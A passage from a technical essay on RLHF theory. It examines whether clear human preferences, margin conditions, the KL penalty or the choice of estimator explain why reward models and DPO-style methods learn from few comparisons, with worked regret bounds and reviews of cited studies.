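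The table shows both bounds for an estimation error of 0.0001, with all constants set to 1.

| Margin parameter $\alpha$ | Published exponent | Published bound | Sharper exponent | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.046 | 1/2 | 0.01 |
| 1/4 | 2/5 | 0.025 | 4/7 | 0.0052 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.01 | 2/3 | 0.0022 |
| 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.0022 | 4/5 | 0.00063 |
| 0.9 | 5/6 | 0.00046 | 10/11 | 0.00023 |
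| approaching 1 | approaching 1 | 0.0001 | approaching 1 | 0.0001 |

The published bound improves on the elementary bound of 0.01 only when $\alpha$ is above 1/2. In Luo and colleagues' example of evenly spread winning probabilities, $\alpha$ is exactly 1/2, so their theorem guarantees no more than what holds for any preferences. Clear preferences still help under the sharper bound, but they at most double the exponent, from 1/2 to 1, whereas in the published comparison they triple it.

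The sharper exponents are older than RLHF for language models. Qian and Murphy's *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules* (2011) studied rules that give each patient the treatment with the best predicted outcome, which is the same kind of greedy choice. Its exponent is 1/2 without a margin condition and $(1+a)/(2+a)$ with one, where $a$ is the power of $t$ in the condition. Substituting $a = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$ gives $1/(2-\alpha)$. Audibert and Tsybakov had already proved the same inequality for a choice between two labels. Luo and colleagues cite both papers. Within RLHF, *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss in performance by a constant times the error in the reward model's parameters. This bound also corresponds to an exponent of 1/2 in the squared error and needs no margin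 condition.

### Is a margin parameter above 1/2 plausible?

Whether the estimator matters depends on how prompts are distributed. Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that problems with continuous inputs should generically have a power of 1 in the margin condition, which is $\alpha = 1/2$ in Luo and colleagues' notation. As prompts change gradually from ones where response A is best to ones where B is best, the reward gap shrinks to zero and then grows again. If the gap changes at a bounded rate, it stays below $t$ over a stretch at least proportional to $t$ in length, so near-ties cannot be rarer than that.

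Audibert and Tsybakov prove a precise version of this for two labels. If the winning probability is smooth and no part of the input region is thinly populated, a power above 1 means that the probability cannot cross 1/2 inside the region. In RLHF, the published theorem would improve on the elementary bound only where one response stays best throughout each connected region of prompts.

This restriction might not apply to real prompts. Questions about cooking and requests for code may form separate clusters with almost nothing in between, so the best response could change from one cluster to the next without passing through a tie. Luo and colleagues assume a smooth reward but allow regions with few prompts, so their condition with $\alpha$ above 1/2 is consistent with their other assumptions. It does require more structure than the phrase "clear preferences" suggests.

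If the list of prompts is finite and has no exact ties, the smallest gap, $h$, is positive. The exponent can then be 1, but the constant may be too large for the bound to be useful. With $h = 0.001$ and an estimation error of 0.0001, the bound $2\,\mathrm{Err}(r)/h$ is 0.2, while the elementary bound is 0.014. At this estimation error, the condition helps only if the smallest gap exceeds 0.014. A value of $\alpha$ therefore means little without its constant.

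### Can two estimators with the same error differ?

They can, and by a wide margin. If winning probabilities are again spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, the share of prompts with a reward gap below a small $t$ is about $t/2$. One reward model is off by 0.007 on every response, always in favour of the worse response. It reverses the ranking only where the gap is below 0.014, so its regret is about 0.00005.

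A second reward model is exactly right on about 95% of prompts. On the other 5%, where the gap is below 0.106, it scores both responses equally and then picks the worse one. Its regret is about 0.0028. Both models have an estimation error of 0.0001, so the second loses over 50 times as much reward with the same preferences and the same estimation error. (It also shows that the exponent 2/3 in the table cannot be improved at $\alpha = 1/2$. Widening the affected range of gaps by a factor $k$ multiplies the second model's estimation error by $k^3$ and its regret by $k^2$.)

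A margin thus helps most when an estimator's errors are evenly small. Audibert and Tsybakov prove a family of inequalities whose exponents are better for estimators that control higher powers of the error or its largest value. At $\alpha = 1/2$, the exponent is 2/3 on the average squared error and 1 on the square of the largest error. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) applies these inequalities to risk-sensitive medical decisions.

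Audibert and Tsybakov warn against using the squared-error inequality to find convergence rates under a margin condition. With two responses per prompt, predicting which one wins is ordinary binary classification, and if rewards are bounded, the regret differs from the excess classification error by at most a constant factor. For ten input dimensions, a smoothness of 2 and $\alpha = 1/2$, their estimator, which fits a small polynomial around each point, has regret of order $N^{-2/7}$ if the prompts have no thinly populated regions. Halving this bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons, compared with about 16,000 times as many for Luo and colleagues' neural network.

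Part of that difference surely comes from a loose proof, so it doesn't show that the network itself learns so slowly. But the gain from clear preferences also differs. Moving from no margin condition to $\alpha = 1/2$ doubles the exponent for the polynomial estimator, from 1/7 to 2/7, but raises it by only half in Luo and colleagues' bound, from 1/21 to 1/14. The improvement therefore depends on the estimator, and their theorem gives a minimum that all estimators share.

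The right estimator can do better still when there is a gap on every prompt. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the regret of the top-scoring response then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof requires the gap in every reward function the estimator could return, as well as in the true one. Because this requirement restricts the estimator's function class, the result is weak support for the claim that only the preferences matter.

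The estimation error also does not have to shrink as data accumulate. Qian and Murphy give an example in which a treatment helps every patient, by an amount that varies as $(x - 1/3)^2$ with some measurement $x$ between −1 and 1. A straight line fitted to this curve by least squares falls below zero for $x$ above 2/3, so the resulting rule withholds the treatment from those patients. Its average outcome is 29/81, when 36/81 was possible. Unlimited data would not change that, even though many other straight lines would treat everyone.

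A straight-line fit can still lead to wrong decisions when the choices differ more clearly. If the benefit is 0.1 higher for every patient, there is a definite gap between the choices everywhere, but the fitted line still crosses zero, at about 0.82, and the rule still withholds a helpful treatment from 9% of patients. A rule based on a more flexible curve would treat them all. The inequality holds in both versions of the example, but it includes an estimation error that never goes away.

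### What did the simulations test?

Luo and colleagues support their theory with two simulations that use two responses per prompt. Each prompt consists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. The true reward of one response is a sine function, with amplitude 2, of a weighted combination of the transformed numbers, and the other response has the negative of that reward. The reward gap therefore ranges from 0 to 4, and the better response wins with probability 0.5 to 0.98 under the Bradley–Terry model. Each reward model trains on 16,384 comparisons.

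The first simulation varies the network from 4 to 4,096 units wide and from 3 to 13 layers deep, with 50 repetitions of each configuration. It holds the preferences fixed and does not vary the margin. Regret falls as the networks grow, stays low across a broad range of sizes, and then rises again. Network size is part of the estimator, so changing the estimator changed regret here. However, many quite different networks did almost equally well, which gives some support to the view that the estimator hardly matters.

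The second simulation redraws up to 80% of the winning probabilities from between 0.4 and 0.6. It fixes the network at a depth of 4 and a width of 64 and keeps the test set clean. As the share of redrawn probabilities grows, regret rises and varies more between runs under both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. Two other reward functions give similar results.

The procedure removes information from the labels but leaves the true reward unchanged, so it is not the direct test of clear preferences that it appears to be. The test set has the same reward gaps throughout, so the margin condition holds with the same $\alpha$ and the same constant at every noise level. Replacing a pair's preference probability with one centred on 1/2 and unrelated to the prompt turns its label into a fair coin flip. With 80% replacement, a pair on which judges split 90 to 10 looks like a 58 to 42 split in the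 data. For pairs close to a tie, finding out which response people prefer then takes about 25 times as many labels, so 16,384 comparisons are as informative as about 650 clean ones.

One could also read the diluted labels as honest votes from a population with vaguer preferences. Even on that reading, $\alpha$ stays the same. Replacing a share $m$ of the labels multiplies every winning probability's distance from 1/2 by $1-m$, which changes the constant in the margin condition but not the power of $t$. At $\alpha = 1/2$ and 80% replacement, the constant grows fivefold. The theorem's distinctive claim is about the exponent, and nothing in the simulation moves the exponent. (In the main simulation $\alpha$ should be about 1/2 anyway, since a sine wave passes through zero at a steady slope. The published bound is no better than the elementary one there.)

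The second simulation does not compare estimators either. It uses one network and the matching likelihood for each preference model, so it cannot show that different methods benefit equally from clear preferences. It also keeps the number of comparisons fixed, so it does not measure how quickly regret falls as that number grows.

Hu and colleagues measured this in a small simulated problem where an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions. Earlier analyses predicted that regret would fall as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of records, while Hu and colleagues' margin theory predicts $n^{-1}$. They varied $n$ from 64 to 512, with 70 runs at each size, and estimated the exponent at −0.96, with a 75% confidence interval of ±0.08. A comparable test for RLHF would vary how quickly near-ties in the true reward become rarer as the gap narrows, measure how fast regret falls with sample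 size, and repeat this with several estimators.

### What can an upper bound explain?

An upper bound limits how large regret can be. To say that RLHF works because preferences are clear, we would also need to know that it works worse when they are unclear, which requires a lower bound. Luo and colleagues do not provide one. Qian and Murphy point out that their own inequality cannot be reversed, since an estimate with large errors may still rank every choice correctly. Small estimation error and clear preferences together ensure low regret, but neither is necessary for it.

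Absolute regret can be lower when preferences are vague. If every prompt has two responses with a reward gap of 0.1, a policy that chooses between them at random loses an average of 0.05 per prompt. If every gap is 3, a policy that picks the worse response only 5% of the time loses an average of 0.15. The first policy has lower regret even though it has learned nothing.

The bound also depends on other quantities that could explain why RLHF works. With a smoothness of 2, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 triples the exponent on the number of comparisons, and reducing the input from ten dimensions to two multiplies it by 2.3. One could as easily conclude that RLHF succeeds because people's preferences depend on only a few features. A guarantee for one estimator is also no evidence against the others. Sun and colleagues prove a convergence rate for neural networks trained with the Bradley–Terry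 loss, yet they would let a binary classifier replace that loss.

The advice to filter out ambiguous pairs does not follow from the margin condition either. The condition describes people's preferences over the prompts that the policy will face, and deleting rows from a dataset does not change those preferences or prompts. In the evenly spread example, dropping the 20% of prompts with a winning probability below 0.6 produces a training set with a gap on every prompt, but users still send the dropped prompts, and the reward model now has no data on them. With two responses, the damage is limited because the gaps on those prompts are small. Choosing at random on all of them would add about 0.02 to average regret. Filtering might still reduce estimation error by removing labels that carry little information, but this would have to be shown for the estimator in use.

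The theory assumes a greedy choice from a short, fixed list, so it also leaves out gradient training and the KL penalty. Under that penalty, a fitted gap that is too small lowers the average true reward even when the ranking is right. In the sky example with $\beta = 0.5$, a fitted gap of 0.5 still ranks A first, so the regret is zero by Luo and colleagues' definition. But the policy gives A only 40% of the time instead of 65%, and the average true reward drops by about 0.24.

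Label noise can cause this kind of shrinkage. If 80% of the labels for the sky example were coin flips, A would win about 55% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model fitted to unlimited data of this kind would still rank the answers perfectly, but the gap between their rewards would be only 0.19. The policy would give A 27% of the time, barely more than the reference model's 20%, unless someone lowered $\beta$ to compensate.

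Kang draws the same distinction between finding the best response and recovering the whole KL-penalised policy. The exponential guarantee applies to the first task, but the existing bound for the second shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) add that the KL-penalised solution exponentiates the fitted reward, so its value depends on errors where that reward is high. The estimation error used here counts every response equally, so it can be small despite a serious error on a response that the policy comes to produce often.

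Within these limits, the theory is useful, and we can use the sharper inequality to calculate how much clear preferences help. Suppose we want to guarantee a regret of at most 0.01. With no condition on preferences, the estimation error must be no more than 0.00005. If every prompt has a reward gap of at least 1, so that at least 73% of judges prefer the best response to any given alternative, the error can be as large as 0.005. Any estimator can then be 100 times less accurate and still meet the guarantee. With a greedy policy, clear preferences therefore reduce the harm from errors in the reward model, provided that those errors do not themselves grow as preferences become clearer.

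## Can preferences be too clear for an estimator?

Preferences can be too clear for an estimator that has to measure how much better one response is than another. When judges nearly all agree, their votes quickly show which response people prefer, but it is hard to tell from those votes whether its advantage is large or huge. Errors in a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood therefore tend to grow as preferences become clearer.

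### Order is easy to learn, and size is hard

The difficulty arises because the logistic curve flattens as the reward gap grows. When the gap rises from 0 to 1, the winning probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73, but when the gap rises from 4 to 5, the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.993. An estimator infers the gap from votes, so on the flat part of the curve a tiny error in the probability becomes a large error in the gap.

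Fisher information expresses this as a number. It measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity, and after $n$ independent observations the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about $1/\sqrt{n \times \text{information}}$. For a Bradley–Terry comparison in which A wins with probability $p$, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is $1-p$ if A wins and $-p$ if B wins. The information is the average squared slope:

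$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is largest at a tie, where it equals 1/4, and it falls towards zero as the judges approach unanimity.

| Winning probability | Reward gap | Information per comparison | Comparisons to settle which response is better | Comparisons to measure the gap to a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.248 | 380 | 400 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.197 | 14 | 510 |
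| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.048 | 1 | 2,100 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 1 | 10,100 |

In the fourth column, the better response's expected lead must be about two standard errors, which makes the majority right at least 95% of the time in every row. From the top of the table to the bottom, identifying the better response comes to require hundreds of times less data, while measuring the gap comes to require 25 times more.

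The last column is based on the same absolute precision for every row, which is a strict standard for large gaps. If a standard error of 10% of the gap is good enough, the four rows need about 10,000, 510, 240 and 480 comparisons, and a gap of about 2.4 needs the fewest. But a KL-penalised policy depends on the gap divided by $\beta$, so absolute error is the relevant measure for such a policy.

### How the difficulty enters the guarantees

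Luo and colleagues' bound on the estimation error includes this effect as a constant. The constant contains the largest log-loss that a single comparison can produce, divided by the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood over the range of possible rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that curvature is $p(1-p)$ at the largest reward gap. This ratio is about 7 when the largest gap is 1, about 230 when it is 4, as in their simulations, and about 24,000 when it is 8.

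The margin condition concerns the smallest gaps and the curvature constant the largest, so the theory works best when all the gaps are moderate. Suppose 1,000 judges compare the two responses to a prompt, and the gap is $h$. The estimation error is then about $1/(2{,}000\,p(1-p))$. Substituting this into the sharper regret bound, $2\,\mathrm{Err}(r)/h$, gives about 0.005 for a gap of 1, 0.007 for a gap of 3 and 0.030 for a gap of 5. The bound is lowest at a gap of about 1.5.

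The decision only gets safer as the gap grows. Even at a gap of 1, the probability that the majority of 1,000 judges is wrong is less than $10^{-50}$. The bound gets worse because it depends on an estimation error that doesn't have to be small for a greedy policy to choose correctly.

Sun and colleagues find the same factor. To convert an error in the predicted winning probability into an error in the reward gap, they divide by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is between the true and the predicted probability. Mistaking 0.99 for 0.999 changes the gap by 2.3, whereas an equally large mistake near 0.5 changes it by less than 0.04. They conclude that judges should compare responses that are fairly close in reward. Elsewhere they recommend comparing responses to different prompts, partly because larger gaps lead to more accurate labels. The two recommendations conflict because close pairs are better for measuring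 gaps, while distant pairs are better for getting the order right.

For large gaps, $1/(p(1-p))$ is close to $e^{\text{gap}}$, so bounds of this kind grow exponentially with the range of rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a bound for DPO in which the number of comparisons needed is proportional to $R^2e^{4R}$, where rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the largest possible reward. Raising $R$ from 5 to 6 multiplies that number by almost 80.

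There are at least two ways around this. One is to measure a large gap in steps. Measuring a gap of 10 directly, to a standard error of 0.1, would take about 2.2 million comparisons. Using three intermediate responses to divide it into four gaps of 2.5 reduces the total to about 23,000.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, build an online algorithm on a similar idea. In each comparison, one response comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed opponent. After a round of training, the improved policy becomes the next opponent, so the opponent never falls too far behind. The number of rounds is about equal to the reward range $R$, and the number of comparisons in their bound grows as $R^7$. Going from 5 to 6 then multiplies it by 3.6. (The proof assumes that winning probabilities are linear in a known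 set of features, though an appendix relaxes this.)

In experiments with a reward model as the judge, the full algorithm beat iterated DPO only narrowly, with a win rate of 73.3% against 72.4% on held-out prompts. A second experiment, more relevant to clarity, compared two versions of iterated DPO. One drew both responses from the current policy, and the other drew one of them from the initial model, which the current policy usually beats. After two rounds, both versions beat the initial model 87% of the time, but the average reward was higher when both responses came from the current policy (−3.35 against −4.09). This is what we would expect if easy wins stop being informative. But drawing both responses from the current policy also improves coverage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clarity.

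The other solution is to ask for more than a vote. Viano and colleagues add an estimate of how much better the chosen response is, and one of their methods combines the DPO loss with a squared penalty for departing from that estimate. An estimate with variance $V$ carries information $1/V$ about the gap, whatever the gap's size. With $V = 1$, 100 independent ratings would measure a gap of 4.6 as precisely as 10,100 votes. Their guarantees therefore avoid the exponential factor, provided the ratings are accurate. In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two main versions had higher average win rates than DPO and the other methods they tried.

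### What happens at certainty

When one response always wins, the maximum-likelihood reward gap between the two responses is infinite, because no finite gap gives a winning probability of exactly 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the losing response then gets a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is. The best policy weights each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and an infinite gap divided by $\beta$ is still infinite.

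They trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward gap is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ of the winning probability $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore adds as much reward as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91, so training will move the policy far from the reference model to make a near-certain win slightly more certain.

Small samples of people are often unanimous, even though people in general rarely are. If each judge has a 0.8 probability of choosing the better response, three judges will all choose it about half the time. At 0.99, even 100 judges will all choose it 37% of the time. A typical preference dataset has only one vote per pair, so every pair looks unanimous.

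In theory the two-stage method has the same optimum as DPO, so it should fail in the same way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it is more robust in practice because reward models underfit. Regularisation keeps their outputs finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks this accidental protection.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, showed that the optimum need not even favour the chosen responses. They consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once every rejected response has a probability of zero and every chosen one has a probability above zero. A policy could therefore minimise the loss while producing the good explanation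 of the blue sky one time in a million, never producing the bad one, and otherwise producing text that no judge has seen. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but doesn't rule it out.

A separate parameter for each response is an extreme assumption, since a language model shares its parameters across all responses. Sharing causes a different problem when the chosen and rejected responses are similar. Fisch and colleagues prove that, for a toy policy that chooses each word independently, DPO training can lower the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one, and that this happens faster when the two share most of their words.

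*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar argument to mathematics, where a correct answer always beats a wrong one. A wrong solution may share most of its steps with a correct one, so suppressing it without limit can damage the correct solution too, even though it is reasonable to give the wrong answer a probability of zero.

Actual training stops long before any gap becomes infinite. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this by assuming that learning on a pair effectively ends when the gradient falls below some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. Write $\Delta = \log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(y_l)$ for the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds towards the chosen response. The shift at which training stops is then

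$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big) \qquad \text{for } \beta > 2\varepsilon$$

When $\beta$ is very small, the gradient is below the tolerance from the start and the policy hardly moves. The policy shifts most when $\beta$ is about $4.6\,\varepsilon$, and the shift declines as $\beta$ increases further. Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter model with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence from the reference model was close to zero at the smallest values of $\beta$, 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$. More sophisticated optimisers partly hide the effect.

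So $\beta$ influences how far DPO moves the policy, but partly by changing the size of the training steps. The learning rate and the length of the run become part of the estimator, because they determine how far the gap has grown toward infinity when training stops.

### A loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is to replace the log-odds with the winning probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), minimises

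$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\bigg[\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\bigg]$$

The DPO loss always falls as the shift grows. The IPO loss is lowest at a shift of $1/(2\beta)$ and rises again beyond it. When judges disagree about a pair, the votes for B have a target of $-1/(2\beta)$ instead, and the shift that minimizes the average loss is $(p - \tfrac12)/\beta$. In effect, IPO uses $p - \tfrac12$ as the reward gap.

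The table shows the results of both methods on the sky example, in which the reference model gives A 20% of the time. With the two values of $\beta$ used, the methods agree when A wins 73% of comparisons.

| Winning probability of A | Bradley–Terry gap | A's share under DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | IPO's gap | A's share under IPO, $\beta = 0.115$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 27% | 0.05 | 28% |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 65% | 0.23 | 65% |
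| 0.95 | 2.9 | 98.9% | 0.45 | 93% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 99.96% | 0.49 | 95% |
| 1 | unlimited | 100% | 0.50 | 95% |

IPO also reverses the effect of clarity on measurement. The standard error of an estimated winning probability is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which shrinks as judges approach unanimity. To measure its gap to a standard error of 0.1, IPO needs about 25 comparisons at $p = 0.55$ and only one at $p = 0.99$, where the Bradley–Terry gap needs 10,100. (The scales differ, so the trend matters more than the absolute numbers.)

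The drawback is that IPO treats a 95% preference and a unanimous one almost alike. It also optimises a different objective, the policy's win rate instead of its average reward. If we want to maximise the Bradley–Terry rewards, IPO will converge to the wrong policy even with unlimited data.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. One has three possible responses, and its data contain a single comparison of each pair, with results that consistently rank the responses. DPO converged to always giving the top-ranked response at every value of $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\beta$ was large.

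As a different remedy, Fisch and colleagues propose fitting an explicit reward model and training the policy to reproduce its reward gaps with a squared loss. Any reward model with finite outputs then gives the policy a finite target. They compared this with DPO and IPO on a summarisation task, using training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. Their methods did much better when the preferences were biased by length and about equally well when they were not. This supports using a reward model when the labels carry a spurious pattern, but the experiment did not vary how clear the preferences were.

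### When does the size of the gap matter?

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. Errors in the size of the gap between two responses' scores are then harmless, and clear preferences only help.

With a KL penalty, an error of $e$ in the gap multiplies the odds of the better response by $\exp(e/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7, and an error of 1 changes them by a factor of about 22,000.

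Even this often does no harm when preferences are clear. In the sky example with $\beta = 0.5$, a true gap of 4.6 gives A a share of 99.96%, and underestimating the gap by 1 lowers it only to 99.7%. Both responses are common enough under the reference model that any large gap gives the preferred one nearly all of the share.

The situation is different when the reference model almost never gives the better response. Suppose it gives A one time in a million. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives A about 1% of the time if 99% of judges prefer A, and 50% of the time if 99.9% do. Telling those two cases apart takes several hundred judgements of the same pair. Mistaking a 99.9% preference for a 99% one lowers average true reward on that prompt by 3.4 units, or 0.32 after allowing for the smaller KL penalty. RLHF is most useful when it can promote good responses that the reference model rarely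 produces, so this case is more important than its rarity in a dataset might suggest.

The best preferences to collect therefore depend on the estimator. Near-unanimous pairs suit a greedy policy, and IPO can use them safely. A maximum-likelihood reward model that feeds a KL-penalised policy also needs closer pairs or ratings to learn how large the gaps are. The clarity of the preferences affects the estimation error that Luo and colleagues' regret inequality takes as given, and the size of this effect depends on the quantity being estimated.

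## Can fast learning be explained without clear preferences?

Fast learning can be explained without clear preferences, though the best-supported alternative concerns a different kind of regret. Luo and colleagues suggest that RLHF needs few comparisons because human preferences are clear. Other researchers attribute fast learning to the KL penalty, which keeps small errors in the reward from doing much harm, or to pretraining, which supplies a model that already gives good responses some of the time. Neither explanation assumes that near-ties are rare.

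### The KL penalty makes small errors cheap

Under the greedy rule that Luo and colleagues study, a tiny error in the fitted reward can change the chosen response and lose the whole reward gap. A KL-penalised policy shifts probability gradually as that reward changes.

Its natural measure is the penalised regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best achievable value of the KL-penalised objective, computed with the true reward. The table shows both kinds of loss for the sky example, with a true gap of 1, $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference model that gives A 20% of the time.

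| Fitted gap | A's share | True reward lost relative to the best penalised policy | Penalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.062 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.047 | 0.0024 |
| 0.99 | 64% | 0.0046 | 0.000023 |
| 1 | 65% | 0 | 0 |

Underestimating the gap by 0.1 lowers the true reward by 0.047, but it also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and the smaller penalty offsets almost all of this loss. The two effects nearly cancel because, at the best policy, a small gain in reward is matched by an equal increase in the penalty. Making the error ten times smaller therefore cuts the lost reward tenfold and the penalised regret a hundredfold.

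Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove this in general. For any fitted reward $\hat r$,

$$\text{penalised regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \tilde\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the KL-penalised policy for some reward between the fitted and the true one. Like Luo and colleagues' inequality, this one holds however the reward was fitted. It has an exponent of 1 on the squared error with no margin condition, whereas the margin theorem approaches that exponent only when every prompt has a clear winner. The two also weight errors differently: here an error matters in proportion to how often the policy gives the response.

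When the true reward belongs to a reasonably simple class, the squared error typically falls as $1/N$ after $N$ comparisons. Reaching a penalised regret of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons, where earlier analyses required $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the smaller of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, so the penalty speeds up learning only once the target regret is below $\beta$.

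Their algorithm collects data in two stages. It first compares responses from the reference model until the fitted reward is accurate to within about $\beta$, then compares responses from the resulting policy. Poor coverage adds a fixed number of comparisons to the first stage but doesn't multiply the number needed in the second. In both stages, the number of comparisons includes a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. The same exponential factor makes very clear preferences hard to measure, so large reward gaps make this guarantee worse.

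*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learner needs no special exploration either. Normally, a learner that always acts on its current estimates can underrate a good response after a few unlucky results and never try it again. The KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate policy gives each response a probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model's, so no response disappears from the data. Total penalised regret over $T$ rounds then grows only as $\log T$. But the bound contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

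### Does the penalty have to be KL?

Fast learning does not require clear preferences, according to Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. In their model, a matrix combines the features of two responses to determine the probability that one beats the other. This allows cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no single reward can describe. They therefore measure how far below a 50% win rate the strongest opponent could push the policy, with a penalty on each side's choice of policy.

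Call this regret $X$, and let $e$ be the typical size of the error in the fitted preferences. Against a copy of itself, a policy wins half the time whatever the fitted preferences are. To first order, an error therefore does harm only in proportion to the distance between the policy and its strongest opponent. A strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward at least as fast as some parabola, limits that distance to the order of $\sqrt{X/\beta}$. Leaving out a smaller term in $e^2$, this gives

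$$X \;\le\; C\,e\,\sqrt{X/\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad X \;\le\; \frac{C^2 e^2}{\beta}$$

The regret appears on both sides, and solving for it gives the square. The argument holds for any estimator and any strongly convex penalty, including several that practitioners use instead of KL.

For a learner that acts on its current estimates, total regret is of order $(\log T)^2/\beta$ or $\sqrt{T}$, whichever is smaller. This result has no $e^{1/\beta}$ factor and does not assume a margin, but it does assume that the learner can sample responses that vary in every direction of the feature space.

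### Low penalised regret is not the same as good answers

A strong enough penalty makes penalised regret small even if the policy has learned nothing. In the sky example with $\beta = 10$, the untrained reference model gives the better answer, A, only 20% of the time. Its penalised regret is still only about 0.008, because the best penalised policy gives A just 22% of the time.

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have the best possible ordinary regret. They study a simpler problem, in which the learner chooses one of $K$ responses in each of $T$ rounds and sees a noisy reward. Penalised regret grows roughly logarithmically when $\beta$ is at least $\sqrt{K/T}$, and as $\sqrt{KT}$ when it is smaller. Weakening the penalty brings the objective closer to plain reward,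 but it also delays the logarithmic regime. With ten responses, that regime begins after about 1,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ and after about 100,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

Without a penalty or a margin, the guarantees are slower. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) bounds total regret in true reward over $T$ rounds at order $\sqrt{T}$, so the bound on average regret per round falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

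The KL explanation thus covers how quickly RLHF reaches its compromise between reward and staying close to the reference model. For two responses and a small error $e$ in the gap, the penalised regret is about $p(1-p)e^2/(2\beta)$, where $p$ is A's share under the best penalised policy. The fast rate comes from the penalty, but a clear preference can still help by making the constant multiplying $e^2$ over a thousand times smaller. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with the same reference model, the regret is about $1.2\,e^2$ for a true gap of 0.1 and $0.0009\,e^2$ for a gap of 1, because the best policy then gives A almost all the time.

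A simulation with a known true reward could test whether the penalty or the margin explains the fast learning. If the penalty does, penalised regret should fall as $1/N$ even when near-ties are common, while the regret of the top-scoring response falls more slowly. If the margin does, the regret of the top-scoring response should fall faster with $N$ when near-ties are rarer, with $\beta$ held fixed.

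### Does bounded regret remove the need for a margin?

Kang studies the same kind of learner as Wu and colleagues but, like Luo and colleagues, judges it only by its top-ranked response. By this measure, the learner's total regret stays below a fixed number, however many rounds it runs. If this result held without clear preferences, it would be the most direct challenge to the margin explanation.

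The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of candidates being fitted, that the fit is exact, and that the class is compact (roughly, a finite list of candidates can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy). It also needs the condition mentioned earlier, a gap of at least some fixed $h$ on essentially every prompt under every candidate reward. The proof then shows that average regret cannot be positive but arbitrarily small:

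1. If two candidate rewards differ by less than $h/2$ everywhere, they pick the same responses, because the difference is too small to overturn a gap of $h$.
2. A finite list of candidates comes within $h/2$ of all the others, so the class contains only finitely many distinct rules for picking a response.
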